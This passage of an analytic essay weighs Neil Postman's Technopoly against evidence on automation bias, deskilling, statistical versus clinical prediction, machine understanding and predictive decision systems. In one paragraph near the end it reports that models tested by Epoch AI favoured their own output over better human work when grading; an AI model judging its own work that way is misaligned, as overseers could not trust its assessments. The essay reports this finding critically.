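
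Pay and feedback reduced deference, but they did not reduce the harm from bad advice. People who got both scored 64.2 per cent on a puzzle without the chatbot and 45.5 per cent when it offered a wrong answer, a drop of about 19 points, compared with about 12 points in the comparison group. The incentives made people better at puzzles, so following the chatbot's wrong answers lowered their scores more.

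Across all the experiments combined, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who did well on a reasoning test, or said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to. Dolan quotes Shaw calling the work "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". The puzzles were artificial, and participants had little reason to care about the answers beyond a small payment.

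### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested Postman's claim more directly by comparing advice from a computer with advice from a person. They recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

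Cadets and members of the public changed their answers about as often when advice seemed to come from an algorithm as when it seemed to come from an analyst. The rates were 6.5 and 6.1 per cent for cadets, and 12.1 and 11.1 per cent for the public. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the full public survey of about 9,000 people found significant differences between types of adviser. If people had a special reverence for computers, as Postman thought, the gaps should have been much larger.

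Cadets cared more about testing. They changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still undergoing tests. Cadets followed wrong AI advice on the easier pictures, where a careful person could check it, in 3.9 per cent of all cases with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

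Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also all attended an American academy and were mostly men. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

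The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of cases in both groups, counting anyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer. This seems to include people who had been right from the start, because the percentage is out of 516, close to the total number of cases with AI advice. The cadets answered five easier questions each, about four in nine of them with advice, which makes roughly 520 cases. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer, so the figure does not show that distrust was much more common than deference.

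### Pathologists and tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 people who work with tissue samples, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated the share of tumour cells in each of 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with help from an AI program. The program made its own mistakes; the researchers did not plant them. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level that one kind of DNA test requires.

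In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI, the expert crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with the program. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38, which are the study's automation bias rate of 7 per cent. The program reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit, but these changes of mind did slightly more harm than good on the question that matters for the DNA test.

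Nobody repeated the task without the program, so some of the 67 might have changed their minds anyway. Pathologists often disagree with one another about such estimates, and the same pathologist may well give a different estimate two weeks later.

Half the estimates had a ten-second countdown. Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 cases each, but the countdown made the mistakes larger. The final estimate was 27.8 points from the truth on average with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Experts with more years in the field moved less towards the program's figure.

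### Why the rates differ so much

Most of the difference comes from the way the studies count:

| Study and group | Rate of following wrong advice | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 79.8% | Wrong answers, when the person had opened the chat |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | 9.0% | All easier pictures with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 3.9% | All easier pictures with AI advice, right or wrong |
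| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts | 7% | All estimates with AI, whether it was right or wrong |

A fairer comparison uses the number of correct answers lost for every 100 times the machine was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment this was about 14. Kahn and colleagues' estimates for the cases with wrong advice give about 18 for the public and 8 for the cadets. The rate for the pathology experts must be above 7, because that figure counts all 560 estimates, including those where the program was right. These results are fairly close, and none of them suggests that most people simply obey the machine.

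The remaining differences probably have several causes. The cadets and pathologists committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, while people with the chatbot could ask it before thinking about the puzzle. Dolan quotes Shaw advising people to form their own answer first. Some evidence supports this advice. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the software made them decide first or wait, though people liked these versions least.

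How far people defer also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the machine. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Changing an answer in the aircraft study took one click, which may have made it easier both to resist bad advice and to accept it. A bank teller who doubts the computer, by contrast, may have to phone another department.

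Expertise usually reduces deference, sometimes too much. Logg and her colleagues found that people who made forecasts for a living gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

### When deference is a mistake

Postman treated obedience to the computer as a fault in itself. But somebody who accepts every answer from a good machine can do better than somebody who checks them. Suppose the machine is right with probability m. A person checks each answer, spoils right advice at rate a and corrects wrong advice at rate b. The person's accuracy is then:

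m(1 − a) + (1 − m)b

The first part is the correct advice that the checker accepts, and the second is the wrong advice that the checker corrects. Someone who accepts all the advice has an accuracy of m.

Suppose a checker spoils 5 per cent of right answers (a = 0.05) and corrects 20 per cent of wrong ones (b = 0.2). If the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, the checker spoils 4.5 right answers and corrects 2 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.875. If the machine is right in 50 of 100 cases, the checker spoils 2.5 and corrects 10, so accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.575. Checking improves accuracy only when the machine's own accuracy, m, is below b/(a + b), which is 0.8 for this checker.

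The people who opened the chat in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected 7.3 per cent of the chatbot's right answers and about 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Checking would have helped them if the chatbot was right less than about 73 per cent of the time. With pay and feedback, that threshold rose to about 84 per cent. An ordinary chatbot now gets puzzles like the bat and ball right nearly every time, so the participants' habit of accepting its answers was probably sensible outside the laboratory, though not in it.

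According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave wants systems whose correct advice helps people and whose wrong advice does them no harm. In the formula, a would then be zero and b would equal the accuracy people reach alone. In the first experiment, such a system would have raised the score from 51 per cent to about 73.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, although a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second test. When the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the checker in the example spoils 4.5 answers for every 2 corrected. Checking is still worthwhile if each correction matters more than about 2.25 times as much as each spoiled answer.

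It also treats b as fixed, but people tend to check a good machine less carefully, so they are less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

A machine that is accurate overall can still be wrong in most of the cases people dispute. In an invented example, accounting software like the Post Office's Horizon runs in 10,000 branches. Money is really missing in 20 of them, and a bug creates a false shortfall in another 30. The software is right about 99.7 per cent of branches, but 60 per cent of the shortfalls it reports are false, so a court that trusted it for its overall accuracy would convict more innocent people than thieves.

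Customers at a bank counter cannot do this calculation because they do not know how often the computer is wrong, either overall or about people like them. The bank could find out, so Postman's complaint is fairer to customers if it is about what the bank fails to tell them.

Some advice cannot be checked against a right answer. Bengio and colleagues also describe a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own views. This shift does not show whether a machine's judgement on such matters is better than a person's.

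### Lost skill in pilots and doctors

People can correct a machine's wrong advice only if they have the skill to recognise it, and that skill usually takes practice. Postman worried that pilots and doctors who relied on machines would lose their abilities.

Relying on automation seems to weaken some of a pilot's skills more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and three colleagues reported a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand and read their instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the computers usually did for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

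The most discussed evidence on doctors comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without it afterwards.

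Bengio and colleagues summarise this as a fall of about 6 per cent in doctors' ability to detect tumours. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of its original level. The rate also measures ability only indirectly, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma to find.

The study was observational. The doctors examined different patients before and after the system arrived, and may have been busier in the second period. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the earlier rate, whereas randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise the detection rate. Either the doctors lost so much skill within three months that the AI could not make up for it, or something else changed, such as the mix of patients. The second explanation seems at least as likely, so the study is a reason to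 look for lost skill but not yet good evidence of how much doctors lose.

Evidence about everyday chatbot use has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their critical thinking. But this may be because people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, the people who used the chatbot regularly reported less enjoyment of thinking than the others. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for a year, then test all the doctors without it.

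*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals must keep up pathologists' skill in reading tissue even as AI takes on more of the work, because nobody can oversee a system without that skill. The formula implies that an expert who checks every result from a very accurate system may do more harm than good, but experts are also the people most likely to notice when the system has stopped being accurate. The program in the pathology study was trained on one collection of breast cancer images. It did well on about half the images in the experiment and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because those came from different collections. A hospital that changed its scanner or began to see different patients could have the same problem, and would need somebody who could read a slide without help to notice it.

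## What machines can and cannot judge

A pathologist who checks a program's estimate of tumour cells treats it as a calculation that may be wrong. Postman was more worried about people who treat a calculation as a judgement. His chapter on computers in *Technopoly* makes three claims about this, often within a page or two of one another:

1. Machines cannot understand anything.
2. Calculation should not replace human judgement in human affairs.
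3. Computers are useless against our most serious problems.

Whether a program understands, how well it predicts, and whether it should have authority are separate questions that need separate evidence. A program might be better than a judge at predicting which defendants will miss their court date without understanding anything, and it might be wrong to put a program in charge of a court even if it understood a great deal.

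### ELIZA and its users

Postman relied heavily on Weizenbaum and his therapist program, ELIZA, for the claim about understanding. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained that the program looked for keywords in whatever the user typed. A keyword triggered a decomposition rule, which split the sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule then fitted some of the parts into a ready-made reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program could take the word between "you" and "me" and print "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum chose to imitate a therapist of Carl Rogers's school, who repeats patients' statements back to them, because such a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion.

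Weizenbaum wanted to study conversation between people and machines. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), he thought ELIZA solved only a limited problem and argued that no general solution was possible, because everyday talk depends so much on context. Many readers took ELIZA for the general solution anyway. Weizenbaum was wrong about the general problem, at least for fluent conversation, which language models can now produce on almost any topic.

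Weizenbaum's observations of ELIZA's users have held up better. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his story about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. This is one anecdote, but it suggests people can become attached to a program even when they know what it is.

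Postman was wrong to write that ELIZA showed how easy it was to meet Alan Turing's test for intelligence. In that test a questioner tries to tell the machine from a person, and ELIZA's users were not trying to. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a proper version in 2025, in which people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time and then said which was human. They picked ELIZA 23 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5's success does not refute Postman's argument, because he thought a machine could print exactly what a therapist would say and still not know what the words meant, or even that they meant anything.

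### Thermostats and the Chinese room

Postman feared that computers were changing how people saw themselves. He describes a "metaphor gone mad", in which people first say that humans are like machines in some respects, then that humans are machines, and finally that machines are human. He concedes that the metaphor did not begin with the computer. Weizenbaum similarly thought that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards a mechanistic view of man, as quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, an article about him.

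Postman's evidence is mostly vocabulary, such as people speaking of "programming" themselves and of their brains as "hard wiring". But people can use mechanical metaphors without taking them literally, as most do when they speak of letting off steam.

His best example of the metaphor's last stage comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who invented the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy wrote that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces the philosopher John Searle's account of asking McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three, namely that the room was too hot, too cold or just right.

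McCarthy's position was more careful than his joke. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he denied that all machinery has beliefs, but said that ascribing beliefs to a system may be useful when it is the best way to express what people know about it. An adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child understands, and the prediction is right. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system to count nothing or a single thing, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

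McCarthy was replying to Searle, who had attacked the remark about thermostats in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. They disagree less than it seems, because McCarthy is talking about when a description is useful and Searle about whether it is literally true. Postman treats McCarthy's remark as a claim about literal truth.

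Searle's main argument is a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and an English rulebook tells him which Chinese shapes to pass back in response. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program does only what he does in the room. Searle concludes that running a program, however good, is never enough to produce understanding.

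The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand nothing. McCarthy disagreed, comparing the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head to Dr Jekyll, who might understand Chinese even though Hyde did not. Searle finds this absurd, but he assumes that nothing in the man could understand what the man does not, which is the point in dispute. The argument at least shows that good answers do not prove understanding, though it does not show that understanding is absent.

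Searle also supports Postman less than Postman supposed. Postman wrote that artificial intelligence "cannot lead to a meaning-making, understanding, and feeling creature". Searle answered the question of whether a machine could think by writing that "we are precisely such machines". He thought an artefact might think too, if it duplicated whatever in the brain causes thought.

No advance in AI could settle this dispute, because Searle assumes from the start that the machine answers perfectly. For the same reason, his argument gives no basis for predicting what a machine will fail to do. Postman sometimes argues as if a machine that understood nothing could not safely act for us, but a thermostat controls the heating very well without understanding anything.

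### Tasks that Weizenbaum would keep from machines

Weizenbaum argued that a computer learns from a different kind of experience than people do, so its intelligence will always be alien in some human matters, and that people should keep certain tasks from computers altogether. This objection does not depend on whether computers understand or how well they perform. McCarthy, in a harsh review of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, took it to say that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he had written the opposite, and that he saw "no way to put a bound" on a computer's intelligence.

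Weizenbaum's example was psychotherapy. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, some of his colleagues looked forward to cheap automated therapy for everyone, and the astronomer Carl Sagan also believed in the idea. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomies also "cure" some disorders. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would do too much harm to the culture.

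The two arguments here are open to evidence in different degrees. The first, quoted in The New Republic, is that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom because nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise. A wiser computer would weaken that argument. The second, the objection to machine therapy, holds even if the therapy works, and there is now some evidence that it does. In a randomised trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder four weeks' access to a therapy chatbot called Therabot. Depression symptoms fell by about half on average, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, but the result makes McCarthy's question a real one. Researchers could also test Weizenbaum's fear by asking such patients whether they had come to think of themselves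 differently, but they could not measure how much of that change would be too much.

Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises Weizenbaum's underlying distinction between deciding and choosing. For Weizenbaum, deciding is computation, which can eventually be programmed, while choosing comes from judgement, which takes in emotions and other non-mathematical factors. This is close to Postman's complaint that faith in calculation has pushed aside the human ability "to see things whole".

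Weizenbaum was less successful at saying which tasks to refuse. According to the writer Stephen Downes, he thought people should reject ideas that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and anything with irreversible and unforeseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. Neither example has held up well. Experiments on animals led to implants that let some paralysed people move a cursor by thought, and speech recognition now produces live captions for deaf people. It also makes intercepted telephone calls easy to search, as Weizenbaum predicted. His concern about irreversibility was reasonable, though. Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes his warning that once an organisation has thoroughly built a computer into its structure, it cannot remove the computer without "fatally impairing the whole structure".

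### Clinicians against formulas

Postman accepted that calculation can be useful when it reveals a pattern people would otherwise miss, but he called it "diversionary and dangerous when applied indiscriminately to human affairs". The evidence against him on this point predates his book, and he did not discuss it.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared how well experienced professionals and simple statistical rules predicted what people would do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners up for parole in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He gave each man a 0 or 1 for each fact and added up the scores. One of the 68 men who scored 16 or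 more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five.

Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 cases:

| Predictor | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score (success means ten or more points) | 86% | 51% |

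The psychiatrists could also mark a man as uncertain, whereas Burgess's rule had to give an answer for everyone.

Later reviews found the same pattern across medicine and psychology. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies and found that mechanical rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average than professionals. According to Recht's breakdown, the rule was clearly better in 46 per cent of comparisons, the two were about equal in 48 per cent, and the professionals were clearly better in fewer than 6 per cent. Other analyses of the same studies found the professionals better in up to 16 per cent. A separate 2006 review of 48 predictions found that the professionals did better in 10 per cent. Meehl wrote in 1986 that no other controversy in social science had so many different studies pointing the same way.

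The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group statistics to individuals. Even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, a particular delinquent does not have an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because he either will or won't, for his own reasons. When doctors made similar objections, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill replied that if every patient really were unique, a doctor's past experience would be no guide either.

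Meehl gave a better example of what a rule can miss. A Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the 90 per cent. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but replied that they also think they have noticed them when they have not, and that the only way to find out is to count how often they are right.

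### Why the formula wins

Recht shows that this result is close to a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will offend again. A forecaster gives each man a probability of reoffending, and somebody scores the forecast by the squared difference between that probability and what happens, counted as 1 for a new offence and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. If q is the share who reoffend and p is the forecast, the average score is:

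q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p equals q, so a rule that gives every man 0.3 gets the best score available from these records, 0.21.

A psychiatrist reading the same records might feel that half of the men were safe and give them a 0.1 probability of reoffending, and that the rest were dangerous and give them 0.5. If the feeling has no basis, 30 per cent of each half will reoffend and the psychiatrist will score 0.25, which is worse than the rule. If the feeling is right, so that 10 per cent of one half and 50 per cent of the other reoffend, the psychiatrist will score 0.17 and beat the rule. But Meehl wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word", because somebody can then add the psychiatrist's opinion to the records, and the improved rule will do as well as the psychiatrist.

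Recht says the comparison between clinicians and statistical rules is rigged, because the choice to score by averages already determines that the rule will win. He calls this metrical determinism. The rule also needs a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data and a future that resembles the past. Recht adds that rules go out of date, and that hospitals sometimes use risk scores for decades even though the scores lose their value within years. Meehl never wanted to abolish clinicians, and thought their expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

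He ends by saying that a decision's effect on a person matters more to that person than its average effect. This is true, but it is a weaker objection than it sounds, because before anyone knows which of the 100 prisoners will reoffend, each of them has good reason to want the method that makes fewer mistakes. His stronger point is that somebody has to choose what to score. A parole board might care about a man's children or whether a sentence was just, and a score for reoffending leaves out both, however accurate it is.

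### Judges and radiologists

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is a careful modern test of Meehl's idea on judges. It uses data on several hundred thousand arrests in New York City to examine whether a machine-learning model could decide better than judges which defendants to release before trial.

Comparing the model with judges is hard because researchers can see what happened only to defendants whom judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on some judges being more lenient than others, though they see similar defendants. They started with the people released by lenient judges, whose behavior after release was known. They then let the model jail the riskiest of them until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results.

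Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues think a large part of the problem is that judges treat accidental details as meaningful. Mullainathan, one of the economists on the study, has since written that even the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Such judges are like the psychiatrist in the example of the prisoners whose feelings have no basis.

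These are simulations, and real judges do not have to follow a model's recommendations. Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score in 2011. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits. The simulations are good evidence that the model ranks defendants better than judges do, but much weaker evidence that a court that adopted it would see less crime.

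A Swedish trial tested AI in breast cancer screening by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system rated each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. The full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not increase false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

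Cancers that appear between screenings matter more to patients because they include the ones that screening missed. Cancers between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The safe conclusion is that the AI group did at least as well with much less labour. A radiologist still made the decision on every scan, so the trial supports replacing some of a doctor's judgement with calculation but did not test replacing all of it.

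Postman's claim therefore fails for predictions of individual human behaviour, where he would probably have expected it to be strongest. When there are only a few possible outcomes and the results are recorded, professionals usually make more mistakes if they trust their own judgement over a good rule.

### From a prediction to a decision

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the best reply to this evidence. It defines "predictive optimisation" as the use of machine learning to predict a future event in a person's life and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants because a model predicts high grades at the end of their first year, but not if it admits everybody above a certain test score or trains a model to copy its admissions officers. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web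 pages, found 47 such systems and studied eight in detail, including the COMPAS score and the hospital software that used cost in place of illness.

Wang and colleagues mainly object that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Kleinberg and three colleagues had argued that many policy problems only need a prediction. For example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, since carrying one does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no such case among the systems they studied. Extra tutoring will not help a student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. A judge who sets high bail because a defendant looks risky may make that defendant more likely to offend again.

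Detention before trial is closer to the umbrella than most examples, because a person in jail cannot miss a court date. But the comparison covers only two options, jail or release. A study published in 2020 found that text message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth among people in New York who had received a summons for a minor offence. Ranking defendants by risk would not have revealed this option. This illustrates Postman's claim that automating a court diverts attention from how to improve it.

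Critics also object that models perform worse in practice than their developers say. Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed it scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers measured 0.63 in 2021, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that a simple model with two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137. This undermines the claims of the company that sells COMPAS, but it is not evidence that judges predict better, since Meehl's point was that people find it hard to beat even very simple rules.

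Some training data may reflect decisions the model is supposed to replace. One hospital model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide who needed less care would have endangered those patients.

The paper makes its most Postman-like argument through an invented example. The state of West Dakota abolishes its minimum driving age and gives licences to anyone whose predicted accident risk is low. It expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenagers and 10 per cent more teenage drivers. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers lose out. Families cannot plan, because nobody knows when a child will qualify. Those who pass think they are safe and drive less carefully, and other children bully those who fail. An age limit predicts crashes poorly,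 but everybody can understand it and wait to reach it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a particular one is not harmful. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they make the milder claim that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". Putting the burden on the developer is sensible, but their default is harder to defend, because without the model the decision goes back to a person. A fair test would ask the same questions about both, since judges also see outcomes only for the defendants they release and use past arrests as a stand-in for crime.

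Recht and the four critics have since co-authored *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which argues that adopting a predictive system changes an organisation's policy and that researchers should study it as a policy change. This leaves a narrower but better version of Postman's claim, that a formula may predict more accurately than a judge but somebody still has to decide which outcome to predict and what to do about it.

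### Football and the stars

Alongside his claim that computers are useless against serious problems, Postman gives examples of lesser things he thought they could not do. When the Dallas Cowboys were winning championships, people credited the computers that helped the team choose players. When the team began to lose, nobody mentioned the computers, which Postman took to show that they "have nothing to do with winning football games". Dallas won the championship again in January 1993, within about a year of his book's appearance. Neither run of results proves much, because a team's record depends on many things. Better evidence comes from the economists Cade Massey and Richard Thaler, who found in 2013 that a player picked by a professional team turned out better than the next one picked at his position only about 52 per cent of the time. The scouts' judgement was therefore scarcely better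 than chance, though computers had not solved the problem either.

Postman also quoted Sir Bernard Lovell, who founded the Jodrell Bank observatory in England. Lovell thought that computerised research was destroying serendipity, or finding valuable things by accident, and believed that such discoveries had almost stopped. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell had found the first pulsar, a spinning star that sends out regular pulses, because she noticed an odd smudge on a paper chart.

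Astronomers still make accidental discoveries, often with a computer's help. In 2007 a team using computers to search old telescope recordings for pulsars found a single burst of radio waves from far outside our galaxy. It was the first of a class of objects that astronomers now study by the thousand. That same year Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher sorting pictures of galaxies online as a volunteer, asked about a strange glowing cloud in one of them. It was a kind of object nobody had recognised before. The software had not flagged it, so Lovell was right about the human eye, but van Arkel would never have seen the picture without the internet.

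Recent evidence about AI supports Lovell better. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists studied was about 4.6 per cent narrower where they used AI, and follow-up work engaged with other researchers 22 per cent less. This is probably because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so researchers move towards those questions. The study is observational, and ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner, which would explain much of the gap in papers and citations but would less easily explain the narrowing. A 4.6 per cent narrowing is far from the "dramatic cessation" of discovery that Postman reported, but it is in the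 direction Lovell feared.

### Proofs, forecasts and serious problems

By the end of 2026, computers were clearly contributing more than speed and volume. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Postman liked to quote Norbert Wiener's remark that if computers had come before the atomic bomb, people would have said that nobody could have built the bomb without them. Somebody might eventually have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI too, although nobody had in 167 years.

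Mathematics suits machines because a proof is either right or wrong. Forecasting world events is closer to what Postman called human affairs. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and programs, and no program had won it before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best programs by 0.26 points a question, which Metaculus's Ben Wilson considers a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. These contests meet Meehl's conditions almost exactly, because their questions have few possible outcomes and their scores are based on averages.

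None of this solves the problems on Postman's list, which were nuclear catastrophe, starvation, broken families, mistreated children, crime and bad schools. But "useless" was too strong a word for what computers can do about several of them. The child-protection score in the randomised trial seems to have prevented some injuries, and the reminders that brought people to court were automated text messages. Postman's claim still holds for choosing goals, such as deciding who should receive food when there is enough for everyone. A better computer would not refute it, because people's disagreement about that question is not about a calculation.

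In much ordinary work, the goal is clear enough but nobody can write down in advance what a good result looks like. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results on 17 November 2026, three days before the Riemann proof. Its staff graded the models' work by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

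In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. The judgement these tasks required is fairly close to the human ability that Postman thought Technopoly had devalued, though he would have had no reason to expect models to come so near to it. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so Epoch could not have relied on them to do the grading. The test covers one organisation's tasks, and models may soon meet the standard that they all miss this year.

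## Education, refusal and law as remedies

Postman looked mainly to schools to prepare people to choose goals. In the last chapter of *Technopoly*, he complains that audiences always ask critics for solutions, then offers "a reasonable response (hardly a solution)" in two parts, one for individuals and one for the culture as a whole.

### The loving resistance fighter

Postman advises each person to become a "loving resistance fighter". By "loving" he means staying attached to the stories and symbols that once made the United States the hope of the world. He notes that the Chinese students who occupied Tiananmen Square in 1989 built a papier-mâché model of the Statue of Liberty.

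The resistance Postman describes consists of habits. Resistance fighters ignore a poll unless they know what the pollsters asked and why. They don't treat efficiency as the main goal of human relations, or precision as the same thing as truth. They are suspicious of the idea of progress and take religion and family loyalty seriously. They keep enough distance from every technology that it always seems "somewhat strange, never inevitable, never natural".

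Most of these habits only help people who have a choice. The congressmen at the pollsters' meeting could have followed the rule about polls that same afternoon, as anyone could. But a claimant can't get a benefit back by keeping a healthy distance from the software that stopped it.

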